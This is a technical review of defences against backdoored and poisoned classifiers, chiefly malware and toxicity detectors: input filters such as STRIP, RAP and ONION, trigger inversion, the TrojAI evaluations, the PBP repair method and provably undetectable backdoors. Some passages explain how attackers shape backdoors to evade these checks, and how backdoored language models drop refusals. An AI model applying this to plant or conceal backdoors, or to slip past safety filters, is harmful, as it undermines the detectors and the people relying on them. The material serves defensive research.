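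Other filters rely on how fast a model learns each example, because image networks often learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning, described in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), picks out the examples with the lowest error early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, instead train a reference model to recognise the poison, which they found much easier than training one to recognise clean data. They report near-perfect removal of backdoors with negligible loss of accuracy.

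It is unclear whether this would work for malware. A detector also learns obviously benign files quickly, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them. In the logistic example, the most useful poison consisted of borderline files, which start with a higher error than typical benign ones.

Screening is also harder when one class is much larger than the other. *RPP* (2026) reports that this imbalance lets attacks succeed with less poisoned data and makes existing defences less accurate and more prone to false alarms. Many detectors train on imbalanced data, such as the traffic records in which only 3% were malicious.

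### Records, limits and access

Provenance records show who supplied each file, when and by what route, which a filter cannot determine from the data alone. An isolation forest flags some files in any dataset, even a clean one, so an owner could check whether the flagged files came from many unrelated users or from a few new accounts. The malware and traffic studies did not measure how much this would help.

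Baracaldo and colleagues proposed a provenance-based defence against poisoning in 2017 that evaluates data by its effect on the classifier's performance. Chen and colleagues point out that this does not work for backdoors, because the damage appears only on triggered inputs and the owner has none to test with.

Limiting how much of the data any one contributor can supply would make large attacks harder. With a cap of ten files per account, an attacker would need 600 accounts to place 6,000 poisoned files, but only three to place Tian and colleagues' 30. Caps also restrict honest software companies that submit thousands of their own products. None of the detector studies tested a cap, so the case for caps rests on calculations like these.

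MITRE and Bowers and colleagues recommend access controls against insiders and stolen passwords, but neither measured how many attacks these would stop.

An owner can also log every label change and require a second person to approve it. The closest evidence comes from D'Onghia and colleagues, who found that false labels made their simple attack far more successful but did not test whether reviewers would notice the changes. Reviewing label changes also doesn't help against clean-label poison.

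Labels can be wrong even if nobody inside the company has changed them. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes "label spoofing", in which an attacker exploits the antivirus products that label Android apps so that harmless apps enter the training data labeled as malware. The attacker aims to cause false alarms or make the detector unusable, rather than to let malware through. A log of internal label changes would not reveal the attack, because the labels were already false when they arrived.

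## Filtering inputs while the detector is running

Screening the training data can miss poison, and it doesn't help an owner who downloaded a model that already had a backdoor. Input filtering works later, on each input that reaches the running detector. Some filters try to spot triggered inputs and raise an alarm. Others disable the trigger so the detector judges the rest of the input. An owner can also get a second verdict from a system that does not share the backdoor. A filter that raises alarms gives a false alarm when it flags an input that carries no trigger.

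### Checking whether the prediction stays steady

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, started from the fact that a typical trigger works on any image. It should therefore keep working after someone lays another picture over the image, whereas an ordinary image treated this way becomes hard to classify. STRIP checks an input as follows:

1. Make N copies of the input (100 in most of the tests).
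2. Mix each copy with a different clean input from a trusted set.
3. Run the mixed copies through the model and record the probability it gives each class.
4. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, which measures how uncertain it is, and take the average.
5. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

If $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives class $i$ for copy $n$, the average is

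$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}.$$

The owner has no triggered inputs to tune the threshold on, so they must set it using clean ones. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the owner picks the value that 1% of clean inputs fall below. At that setting, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of five tests on digits, small photographs and traffic signs, and missed 1.85% in the fifth. Ten copies were enough for the traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds.

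### Why two classes are harder

In a detector with only two classes, a prediction that gives one class the probability $p$ has entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With two classes, a steady 99% prediction has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and an even split has the maximum of 1 bit. With ten classes the maximum is 3.3 bits, so the gap between a steady prediction and an uncertain one can be larger.

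A bigger problem is that the attacker's target class, "benign", is also the correct class for most ordinary inputs. If the trusted set is mostly benign too, STRIP will often mix two benign inputs, and the model may stay 99% sure that the result is benign. To avoid flagging these inputs, the owner has to lower the threshold, and triggered inputs may then no longer fall below it.

The formula can also give a low entropy when the verdict changes from copy to copy. Suppose half the mixed copies come out as 99% benign and the other half as 99% malicious. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits, the same as if the verdict had never changed. Averaging the probabilities first and then calculating the entropy would give 1 bit.

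STRIP works best when the trigger overwhelms everything else in the input, but a trigger in a detector only has to outweigh the evidence of malice. In the logistic example, the trigger lowered the predicted probability that typical malware was malicious to 12%, which has an entropy of 0.53 bits. A typical benign file, at 1.8%, has an entropy of 0.13 bits. Even before any mixing, a test that flags low entropy would therefore rate the benign file as more suspicious than the malware.

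In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) adapted STRIP to text by replacing 70% of the words in each copy of the input with important words from other texts. In one test, where the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, taking the replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class helped considerably.

| False alarm rate | Triggered reviews missed, words from both classes | Triggered reviews missed, words from the opposite class |
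|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| 3% | 10.3% | 2.05% |
| 1% | 24.0% | 7.10% |
| 0.5% | 32.6% | 19.9% |

For a malware or spam detector, the equivalent would be to mix every input it classifies as benign with known malicious ones. Misses rise quickly as the false alarm rate falls, and the lowest false alarm rate in the table is well above the 0.1% that malware detection often requires.

The trigger in those reviews was seven words out of about a hundred. If STRIP replaces 70% of the words at random, at least one of seven trigger words survives in about 92% of the copies, but a single trigger word survives in only 30%. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested STRIP in *RAP* on toxicity filters with a trigger of one word or one sentence. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, STRIP missed 11% to 88% of triggered messages from Twitter and 69% to 83% of those from the Jigsaw collection of online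 comments (unrelated to the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack).

Their own method, RAP, adds one rare word to each message instead of replacing most of it. The owner first adjusts only the model's internal representation of that word, until adding it to clean inoffensive messages lowers the predicted probability that they are inoffensive by a set amount, such as 10 percentage points. A trigger keeps that probability high, so RAP flags any message whose probability hardly drops. It missed at most 0.2% of triggered Twitter messages and up to 9.7% of triggered Jigsaw comments. It also caught about 96% of triggered messages when tested against Kurita and colleagues' attack, whose backdoor survives fine-tuning. RAP needs two predictions per message, compared with 101 for STRIP with 100 copies, but the owner must be able to edit the model's weights.

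Both methods assume that a trigger works on almost any input. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in *STRIP* that their method was unsuited to triggers that work only on some classes, and the selective *Jigsaw Puzzle* backdoor evaded it.

### When triggered inputs change more

For intrusion detectors, Yudin and colleagues flagged inputs whose scores changed unusually much, the opposite of the signal STRIP uses. Their detector read the raw bytes of network traffic. To test an input, they replaced its most influential bytes with values from a random malicious example, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the malware scores. They did the same with more and more bytes, up to 200, and measured how far the average moved from the original score.

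With 100 bytes overwritten, the score of triggered traffic changed by about 225%, and that of familiar clean traffic by 25% to 75%. STRIP is designed to leave the trigger working, while this method damages it, so the score of a triggered input can change less than that of a clean one under STRIP but more under this method. In the logistic example, the score of malware that loses its trigger rises from −2 back to +4. An owner who does not know the trigger cannot tell in advance whether a given alteration will leave it intact.

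New but harmless traffic is a problem for this method. When Yudin and colleagues left Gmail out of one detector's training data, the scores of Gmail traffic changed by about 150%. The best thresholds across their detectors were between 140% and 160%, so a filter set this way could raise many false alarms whenever a network starts using a new application. An earlier filter, DUBIOUS, did worse. It caught 96% of triggered traffic but misclassified 32% of inputs overall, mostly through false alarms, and its error rate rose to 72% when the Gmail traffic was unfamiliar.

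On Android apps, the perturbation method also gave its strongest signal for triggered inputs and its second strongest for unfamiliar malware. That test used 10,000 altered copies of each app at every perturbation level, which is a lot of computation for a filter that has to check every app.

### Disabling the trigger

An owner can try to disable triggers by converting every input to a standard form before the detector reads it, which doesn't require knowing which inputs carry a trigger. For a program file, this could mean removing data stored after the end of the program, blanking header fields that the system ignores, and writing the rest in a fixed layout. For text, it could mean deleting invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and standardising spaces and capitals.

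Whether filtering works depends on where the trigger is. D'Onghia and colleagues added their simple trigger where it did not affect how the program ran, so a thorough clean-up might remove it. Their success rates are for uncleaned files. The real-code version of *Jigsaw Puzzle* uses triggers made of code taken from harmless apps, and a clean-up tool would have trouble telling that code from the rest of the program.

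Cleaning also has drawbacks. Installers often append the files they install to the end of the program, and malware can hide there too, so the owner would have to scan the discarded part separately. Changing a signed file can invalidate its signature, which is a reason to clean only the copy that the detector reads. The owner should also train the detector on cleaned files, because otherwise the cleaned inputs will differ from the training data and accuracy may suffer. If cleaning also removes the trigger from the training files, the model never learns it.

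For text, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed removing words that do not fit their surroundings. Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the whole text has perplexity $p_0$, and the text without word $i$ has perplexity $p_i$, the word's suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

ONION scores each word by how much removing it lowers the text's perplexity. A random word in the middle of a sentence makes the text much less probable, so it gets a high score. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

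Across three datasets and five kinds of attack, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one attack on film reviews, it removed 76% of the trigger words. The attack always worked when the trigger word remained and worked 18% of the time when it was removed. ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 ordinary words from each clean review, with little effect on accuracy.

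ONION did worse on offensive language. In Qi and colleagues' test of a BERT filter for offensive tweets, a backdoor triggered by rare words still worked 53% of the time after ONION was applied. Yang and colleagues found much the same in the *RAP* tests. They explained that insults are often rare words too, so ONION can delete them along with the trigger. The message then passes because nothing offensive is left in the copy the filter reads, but the recipient may still see the original.

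This could also let through offensive messages that never had a trigger. An owner could prevent that by running the detector on both the original and the cleaned text and blocking the message if either is flagged as offensive. This check would still miss a triggered message whose insults had been deleted, because the trigger makes the detector pass the original and the cleaned copy has no insults left to detect.

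ONION has little effect on triggers that read naturally. In the *RAP* toxicity tests, 94% to 99% of triggered messages still passed when the trigger was a whole sentence. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that, on a news classifier, ONION cut one attack's success rate to between 26% and 50% but left two others at 98% or higher. ONION is also slow on long messages because it calculates perplexity once for every word. Erase-and-check, which comes with a certificate, also deletes parts of a prompt, but it classifies the shortened versions instead of judging which words look odd.

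In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared filters on backdoored language models, which answer prompts rather than classify them. They used ONION to flag prompts instead of deleting words from them. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught between 0% and 9.7% of triggered prompts, depending on the backdoor. BEAT checks whether adding the user's prompt to a harmful request makes the model less likely to refuse. It caught every triggered prompt for one backdoor and 90% for another, but at most 1.5% for each of the other three.

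Shen and colleagues did much better when they recovered likely triggers from the backdoored model and had a second language model look for them. This caught 80% to 100% of the triggered prompts. To recover the triggers, they had to know what kind of bad behaviour the backdoor caused. A detector's owner can usually guess this, since an attacker nearly always wants malicious inputs labelled benign.

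### Getting a second verdict

Antivirus companies can run a suspicious file in a sandbox and judge it by its behaviour, such as which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. A trigger that alters a file's features or bytes does not change the harm the program does, so running it in a sandbox should still expose the malware.

A sandbox will miss some malware that has no trigger, because some programs wait before doing anything harmful or check whether they are running in a sandbox. Severi and colleagues' sandbox missed 7% of unaltered malware.

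A triggered file may also never reach the sandbox. Yang and colleagues note in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware classifiers often serve as a first line of defence and send only difficult cases on to slower analysis. A backdoored classifier can label a triggered file benign with enough confidence that the file doesn't count as difficult. The owner therefore also has to sandbox some of the files that the classifier labels benign.

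Sending all of them would be expensive. If each run took two minutes, a million files a day would keep about 1,400 sandboxes busy around the clock. A random 1% sample would need 14. Any one triggered file would probably be left out of the sample, but if an attacker sent 100 of them, a sandbox that recognises 93% of malware would have about a 61% chance of catching at least one. An analyst could then investigate why the classifier had passed it.

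A second detector trained on separate data takes less computation to run. Suppose the first detector passes 97% of triggered malware, as in Severi and colleagues' least restricted attack, and a clean second one misses 5.52%, as the *EMBER2024* scanner did. If their errors are independent, about 5.4% of the triggered malware gets past both. But if a file is blocked when either detector flags it, two detectors with false positive rates of 1% each could wrongly block up to 2% of benign files.

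Independent detectors are hard to obtain when antivirus companies train on files from the same public upload services. An attacker could reach several companies by uploading poisoned files once. Two detectors trained on those files may learn the same trigger, even if one uses decision trees and the other is a neural network. Two text filters built on the same downloaded model can also share a backdoor.

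Even an honestly trained second detector fails if the trigger is also a good disguise, as the largest alterations in the drift-detector study were.

Nested training uses disagreement between models to find poisoned training data, and such disagreement can also be a warning at run time. The detector's owner could send inputs on which the models disagree to a sandbox instead of blocking them immediately, which would limit false positives.

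### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector receives 1,000,000 benign inputs and 100 triggered ones. A filter that catches 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones would raise 90 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, and miss 10 triggered inputs. Only about one alarm in 112 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 840 hours to check them all.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
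|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

The table assumes that the filter still catches 90% at the lower false alarm rates, which is optimistic. In Gao and colleagues' better version of STRIP for film reviews, lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% reduced the share of triggered reviews caught from 93% to 80%.

A second automatic check can reduce the analysts' work. If the owner sent all 10,090 flagged files to a sandbox that recognised 93% of malware and wrongly flagged 1% of benign files, about 184 alarms would remain, and 84 of them would be real. The two checks together would miss 16 of the 100 triggered files.

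Alarms may also be easier to judge together than one at a time. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that an attacker who reuses a trigger could leave a recurring pattern in stored input logs even if the model looks clean. Harmless files can also share a pattern, for example because they use the same installer, so an analyst would still have to trace the pattern's source.

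### Attackers who know about the filter

If a filter depends on one sign of a backdoor, an attacker can try to hide that sign. Gao and colleagues tested this against their own filter in *STRIP* by training a backdoored image classifier whose predictions on triggered images were no longer steady. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and STRIP could no longer separate triggered images from clean ones. However, predictions on clean images now had unusually high entropy, so an owner who checked for this would have had a warning. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a later attack that also avoided this warning sign and still succeeded 95% of the time.

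Newer filters have the same weakness. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that attackers can weaken several filters that examine individual inputs by building the backdoor so that clean and triggered inputs behave alike. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker could also evade RAP by training the model to respond to added words the same way whether or not the trigger is present.

Designing a backdoor to evade a filter like STRIP requires control over how the model responds to altered inputs. An attacker who supplies the finished model has the most control, while one who can only add correctly labelled files to a public feed has much less. The second attacker may not need to adapt, though, since the *Jigsaw Puzzle* backdoor used correctly labelled apps and escaped STRIP without being designed to do so.

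Published results give little indication of how well most defences would withstand attack. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds and found that researchers almost never tested defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on two sets of small, simple images. The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers, using harder images and stealthier attacks, and some defences did much worse than their developers had reported. The original tests had also rarely included clean-label attacks, the kind that outsiders are most likely to use against a malware detector.

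## Inspecting and repairing the trained detector

An owner who downloaded a trained detector often has no training data to screen, but can still search the model for a trigger, look for signs of tampering in its weights, or try to repair it without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. Wang, Yao and colleagues published the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019 for image classifiers with many classes. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut into one class, so a small change should be enough to move any image there. For each class $t$, the method searches for a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$ to replace it with. It minimises

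$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\ t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error when the desired answer is $t$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the last term penalises large masks. If $s_t$ is the size of the mask found for class $t$, the class's anomaly index is

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if a class has an unusually small mask and an index above 2.

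This comparison fails when there are only two classes. Suppose the masks have sizes 5 and 95. The median is 50 and both sizes are 45 away from it, so the MAD is 45 and both classes have an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any two unequal sizes give this same value, so the index can never reach 2.

Comparing the two sizes directly is not much better, because malicious and benign inputs differ in ways unrelated to a backdoor. Even with a clean detector, a small change to the input may be enough to pass malware as benign, while the reverse may take a large one. The owner needs to know how small a change would get malware past clean detectors of the same kind. Having only two classes saves time, since the owner needs to search only for changes that turn a malicious verdict into a benign one.

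The search follows the slope of the model's output, so it works best when part of a trigger has part of the effect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called GRASP that weakens this gradual response and gets past slope-based searches. Decision trees have no slope to follow, because their scores change in jumps. When the model's input is a table of file features, the search can also return a combination of values that no working file could have.

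### Classifying models by their weights or answers

Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. MNTD does this using each model's outputs on a set of queries, so it needs no access to the weights, but it failed against *Jigsaw Puzzle*. Weight analysis instead gives the classifier a numerical summary of each model's weights, and it needs no inputs to run through the model.

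Two networks can behave identically while storing their neurons in different orders, so comparing their weights position by position can be misleading. One solution is to use quantities that don't depend on order, such as the average, extremes and overall size of each layer's weights. Another is to sort the weights within each layer's array. Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 for one group of fine-tuned networks whose neurons were already in matching order.

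Fine-tuned models are easier to inspect because the owner can subtract the original model's weights and examine only the changes. This could help the owner inspect a prompt filter built on a public language model, provided the original model had no backdoor.

Once the classifier exists, checking a model takes little time, but the check produces only a probability and no trigger that an analyst could test. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights first and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

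### The TrojAI rounds on malware and network detectors

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a research programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models and released some of them, labelled as clean or backdoored. Research teams then submitted inspection tools to a server at NIST, which ran them on models the teams had not seen.

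Three rounds used detectors of malicious inputs, all of them neural networks with clean-label backdoors:

- **PDF files.** The organisers trained networks of two to seven layers on 9,000 benign and 10,982 malicious documents, using 135 features per document. A trigger covered 3 to 30 features, and the organisers kept only poisoned examples that could correspond to a valid PDF.
- **Android apps.** The data came from 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps. Triggers could change only certain entries in the file where an app declares the hardware and permissions it needs. Before the round, the organisers tried existing inspection methods, and the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest attack.
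- **Network traffic.** These models separated botnet traffic from harmless traffic by reading the first 784 bytes of each session as a small grey image. They were ResNets, a much deeper type of network. Triggers could appear only in the content of packets, so the headers stayed valid.

The score tables call these rounds Malware Detection I, II and III, following the order in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*.

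| Round | AUC, simple weight statistics | Error score of that method | AUC, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.67 to 0.80 with other weight features; 0.91 with gradients |
| Android apps | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.99 with trigger inversion |
| Network traffic | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.71 with trigger inversion |

The error score is cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. A tool that gave every model a 50% chance of being backdoored would score 0.69, and the weight statistics did worse than that on network traffic. An AUC of 0.72 means that if one clean and one backdoored model are picked at random, the clean one looks more suspicious 28% of the time.

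Model size may be part of the reason. In a separate test with one dataset and one type of trigger, inspection became less accurate as the models grew. A large network can store a backdoor as many tiny weight changes, which are harder to detect than the larger changes a small network needs. But Reese and colleagues warn that larger models also produce more features, which makes the inspection tool harder to train. Because the three rounds differed in their data as well as in model size, comparing them cannot show how much model size mattered.

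### Overfitted tools and natural trojans

Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and see its score, so they could tune a tool to the test models without making it better at finding backdoors elsewhere. The organisers kept another set of models to check for this. In later rounds they also released fewer example models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, to encourage methods that work more generally.

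A tool's accuracy can also depend on how closely the suspect model resembles the models the tool was trained on. A method that applied logistic regression to model weights had an AUC of 0.96 in a 2022 round on object detection, which used one dataset and two network designs. In a 2023 round with more varied datasets and designs, its AUC was 0.52, little better than guessing, while a trigger inversion tool reached 0.93. The owner of a detector from an unfamiliar supplier is closer to the second situation and may not know how the supplier trained it. The high scores on PDF and Android models therefore don't show that the same tools would work on a commercial detector.

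TrojAI also found that clean models often have weaknesses that work like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass. Natural trojans fit the natural-feature argument, and they cause false alarms because trigger inversion finds them as easily as planted triggers. In the network-traffic round, models could learn particular addresses in the packet headers as shortcuts. The organisers repeated the round a month later with random addresses.

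Ex-Ray is a tool for reducing these false alarms. It identifies the internal features that separate two classes of clean images, and treats a recovered trigger as natural if it relies on much the same features. Adding it made three existing tools for inspecting image classifiers 2% to 41% more accurate. It might work less well on clean-label attacks against malware detectors, where the trigger can consist of values common in benign software and so resemble a natural difference between the classes.

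### Why triggers in language models are hard to recover

The vocabulary search in *ToxScreen* gave mixed results on prompt filters. Hughes and colleagues reported results across all the kinds of backdoor in the benchmark, which also includes models trained to drop refusals or change their tone. The real trigger was always among the candidates, and it ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

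Three other methods build a trigger step by step by following the model's gradients, but none recovered a planted trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, because those produced the same behaviour as the planted triggers.

In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give several reasons for the difficulty. A language model has many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt asks for it, so a defender has to know which harmful behaviour to look for. Poisoning also made many of the models easier to jailbreak in general, which created more false leads. The internal activity associated with refusal, which the researchers had hoped would show signs of tampering, looked much the same in most clean and backdoored models.

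The first problem is smaller for detectors, because the owner knows that the attacker wants malicious inputs labelled benign. The second problem remains, because an input that fools the detector may do so through ordinary evasion rather than through a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues had more success with a measure of how the input and the weights interact. Let $B$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, $\theta$ its weights and $x$ its input. The measure is based on

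$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},$$

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. They compared the largest singular value of $M$, a measure of its overall strength, with and without each candidate trigger. Planted triggers usually reduced it by at least 20%, while most jailbreaks did not. The post gives a recovery rate of 42% for this approach, compared with zero for two of the gradient searches, but the paper does not repeat the figure. The researchers define the measure for refusal and tone, not for filters that label prompts safe or unsafe.

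All these triggers were simpler than those a determined attacker might use. Hughes and colleagues expect methods that fail on these triggers to fail on more sophisticated ones too.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning often fails

The logistic classifier shows why fine-tuning on clean data may leave a backdoor in place. Apart from any general penalty on large weights, only examples that contain the trigger change the trigger's weight, and the clean data may contain none. In a deep network, changes to other weights may disrupt the backdoor by accident, which could be why retraining removed the simple backdoors that D'Onghia and colleagues studied.

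*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a repair method for malware classifiers. The method assumes that the owner can read and change the weights and has a small set of clean, correctly labelled files that represents the training data. The owner does not need to know the trigger, the poisoning rate or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

The method relies on batch normalisation layers, which many networks contain. During training, these layers record the average and variance of the activations passing through them. If the training data included poisoned files, the records include their effect. PBP uses the records as follows:

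1. Start a new network with random weights and train it on the clean files. Besides classifying them correctly, it has to match the activation averages and variances recorded in the suspect model.
2. In each layer, mark the parts of the network with the largest gradients during this training. They contribute most to reproducing the suspect model's activations, so the method treats them as likely parts of the backdoor.
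3. Discard the new network and add a little random noise to the suspect model's weights.
4. Fine-tune the suspect model on the clean files, alternating between normal updates and updates that reverse direction for the marked parts.

The reversed updates push the suspected backdoor away from its current state. The normal updates limit the damage to the rest of the model, because the marked parts also help with ordinary classification.

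### How well PBP worked

Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP against Severi and colleagues' attack on EMBER and against the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack on Android apps. The table shows results when the clean set is a tenth the size of the training data.

| Data and poisoning rate | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PBP | Accuracy on clean files, before and after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
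| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0%, 96.6% |
| EMBER, 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 15.4% | 98.9%, 96.5% |
| EMBER, 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% | 99.0%, 96.4% |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5%, 96.8% |
| Android, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6%, 96.9% |
| Android, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6%, 96.9% |

PBP reduced attack success from 100% to almost zero in some of the Android tests, but on EMBER at least 15% of triggered malware still got through, so the near-zero figure in the paper's summary does not hold for every test.

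On EMBER, an untampered model passed 70% of the triggered malware, so removing only the effect of the poison would have left the attack's success rate near 70%. PBP brought it far below that by making the model more likely to classify files as malicious. On Android, an untampered model passed only 0.01% of the triggered malware, so those tests give clearer evidence that PBP removes a backdoor.

Nguyen and colleagues say the lost accuracy comes from benign files that the repaired model classifies as malicious. Half of EMBER's test set is benign, so if every extra error in the 1% test were a false positive, the false positive rate would rise by about 4.8 percentage points. Many malware detectors must keep that rate below 0.1%.

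PBP reduced accuracy more when it had less clean data. With a clean set 1% the size of the Android training data, it reduced attack success to between 0.7% and 4%, but accuracy fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%. About 90% of the apps in that dataset are benign, so a model that labeled every app benign would be almost as accurate as the lowest of these results. Twenty more rounds of ordinary training after the repair can recover some accuracy. In the Android test at 0.5% poisoning with the larger clean set, this raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.2%, but attack success also rose, from 3.8% to 5.7%.

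Other forms of fine-tuning sometimes did better than PBP. On Android at 2% poisoning, two methods that reset or shift the final layer cut attack success to 0.03% or less with almost no loss of accuracy, while PBP left it at 4.7%. But at 0.5% poisoning the same two methods left attack success at 70% and 81%, and neither helped on EMBER. An owner who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell in advance whether they will work.

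PBP also depends on the files used for repair being clean. Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting them from public malware archives, which an attacker might already have poisoned, and say the effect of poisoned repair data needs further study. PBP does not apply to tree-based detectors, because they have no activations or batch normalisation layers.

### Pruning and incomplete repairs

Pruning removes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their language models. When they removed half the attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another), the average success rate of backdoors designed to bypass refusal fell from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of another kind of layer lowered it to 7%. In both cases the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test.

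Pruning worked less well against backdoors that changed a model's tone. Removing half the components lowered attack success from 46% to about 26%, but it also cut the score on the knowledge test from 58% to about 44%. When 90% were removed, knowledge scores fell to about chance level, yet attack success rose to between 61% and 81%.

TrojAI scored repairs by combining the reduction in attack success with the accuracy that remained:

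$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is accuracy on clean inputs or, for language models, a general knowledge score. A perfect repair scores 1. Reese and colleagues show seven entries for a language-model round, and the best scored 0.52. They call complete backdoor removal an unsolved problem and say that an owner cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

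Fidelity can understate the harm to a detector. PBP's result on EMBER at 1% poisoning has a fidelity of 0.82. The lost accuracy lowers that score by only 0.02, even though it could mean thousands of extra false positives.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient inspection. They proved this separately for defenders who can only query a model and for defenders who can also examine its internals.

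The version designed to evade defenders with query access can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, so finding even one input on which the altered and original models give different answers would mean forging a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, which makes this backdoor an exception to Sun and colleagues' conclusion that no backdoor is really secret.

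A defender who could inspect the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures. Reese and colleagues similarly say that an owner can find backdoors built into a network's structure by comparing the network with its published design.

The stronger version holds even if the defender has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. The main example is random Fourier features, a method that converts each input into randomly chosen wave-like features and trains only a final layer on them. The attacker trains the model correctly but secretly controls the random choices. Distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

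| Result | What the defender can use | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only version | Answers from the model | Any classifier | Nobody can forge the signatures |
| Full-access version | Weights and training data | Random Fourier features | A lattice-based problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Full-access version | Weights and training data | Some networks with one hidden layer of random weights | A statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard |

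In both versions the attacker supplies the trained model, so neither applies to someone who can only upload files to a public feed. An owner who trains the model in-house, with random numbers from a trusted source, also avoids the full-access version. The proofs don't rule out detecting other backdoors, and the TrojAI tools found many ordinary ones. Certified detectors such as CBD can guarantee detection of limited classes of attack, but no efficient test can detect every backdoor if the proofs' assumptions hold.

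### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that an owner can sometimes neutralise even an undetectable backdoor. The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control.

The simplest illustration uses inputs made of bits and a correct rule $h$ that is linear, meaning that it outputs whether a fixed selection of the bits contains an odd number of ones. For any input $x$ and any random string of bits $r$,

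$$h(x) = h(x \oplus r) \oplus h(r),$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits and discards the carry. The owner never gives the model $x$ itself. The owner asks about $x \oplus r$ and $r$, each of which looks completely random on its own, so a trigger in $x$ has no special effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of $r$ makes errors very rare.

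Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results of this kind for two groups of problems. When the correct answers are numbers close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the owner can correct the model's answers one input at a time. When the correct answers are yes or no and close to a rule built from a few strong patterns in the input bits, such as a short decision tree, the owner can build a new model without the backdoor. Both methods need only the suspect model's answers, not its weights.

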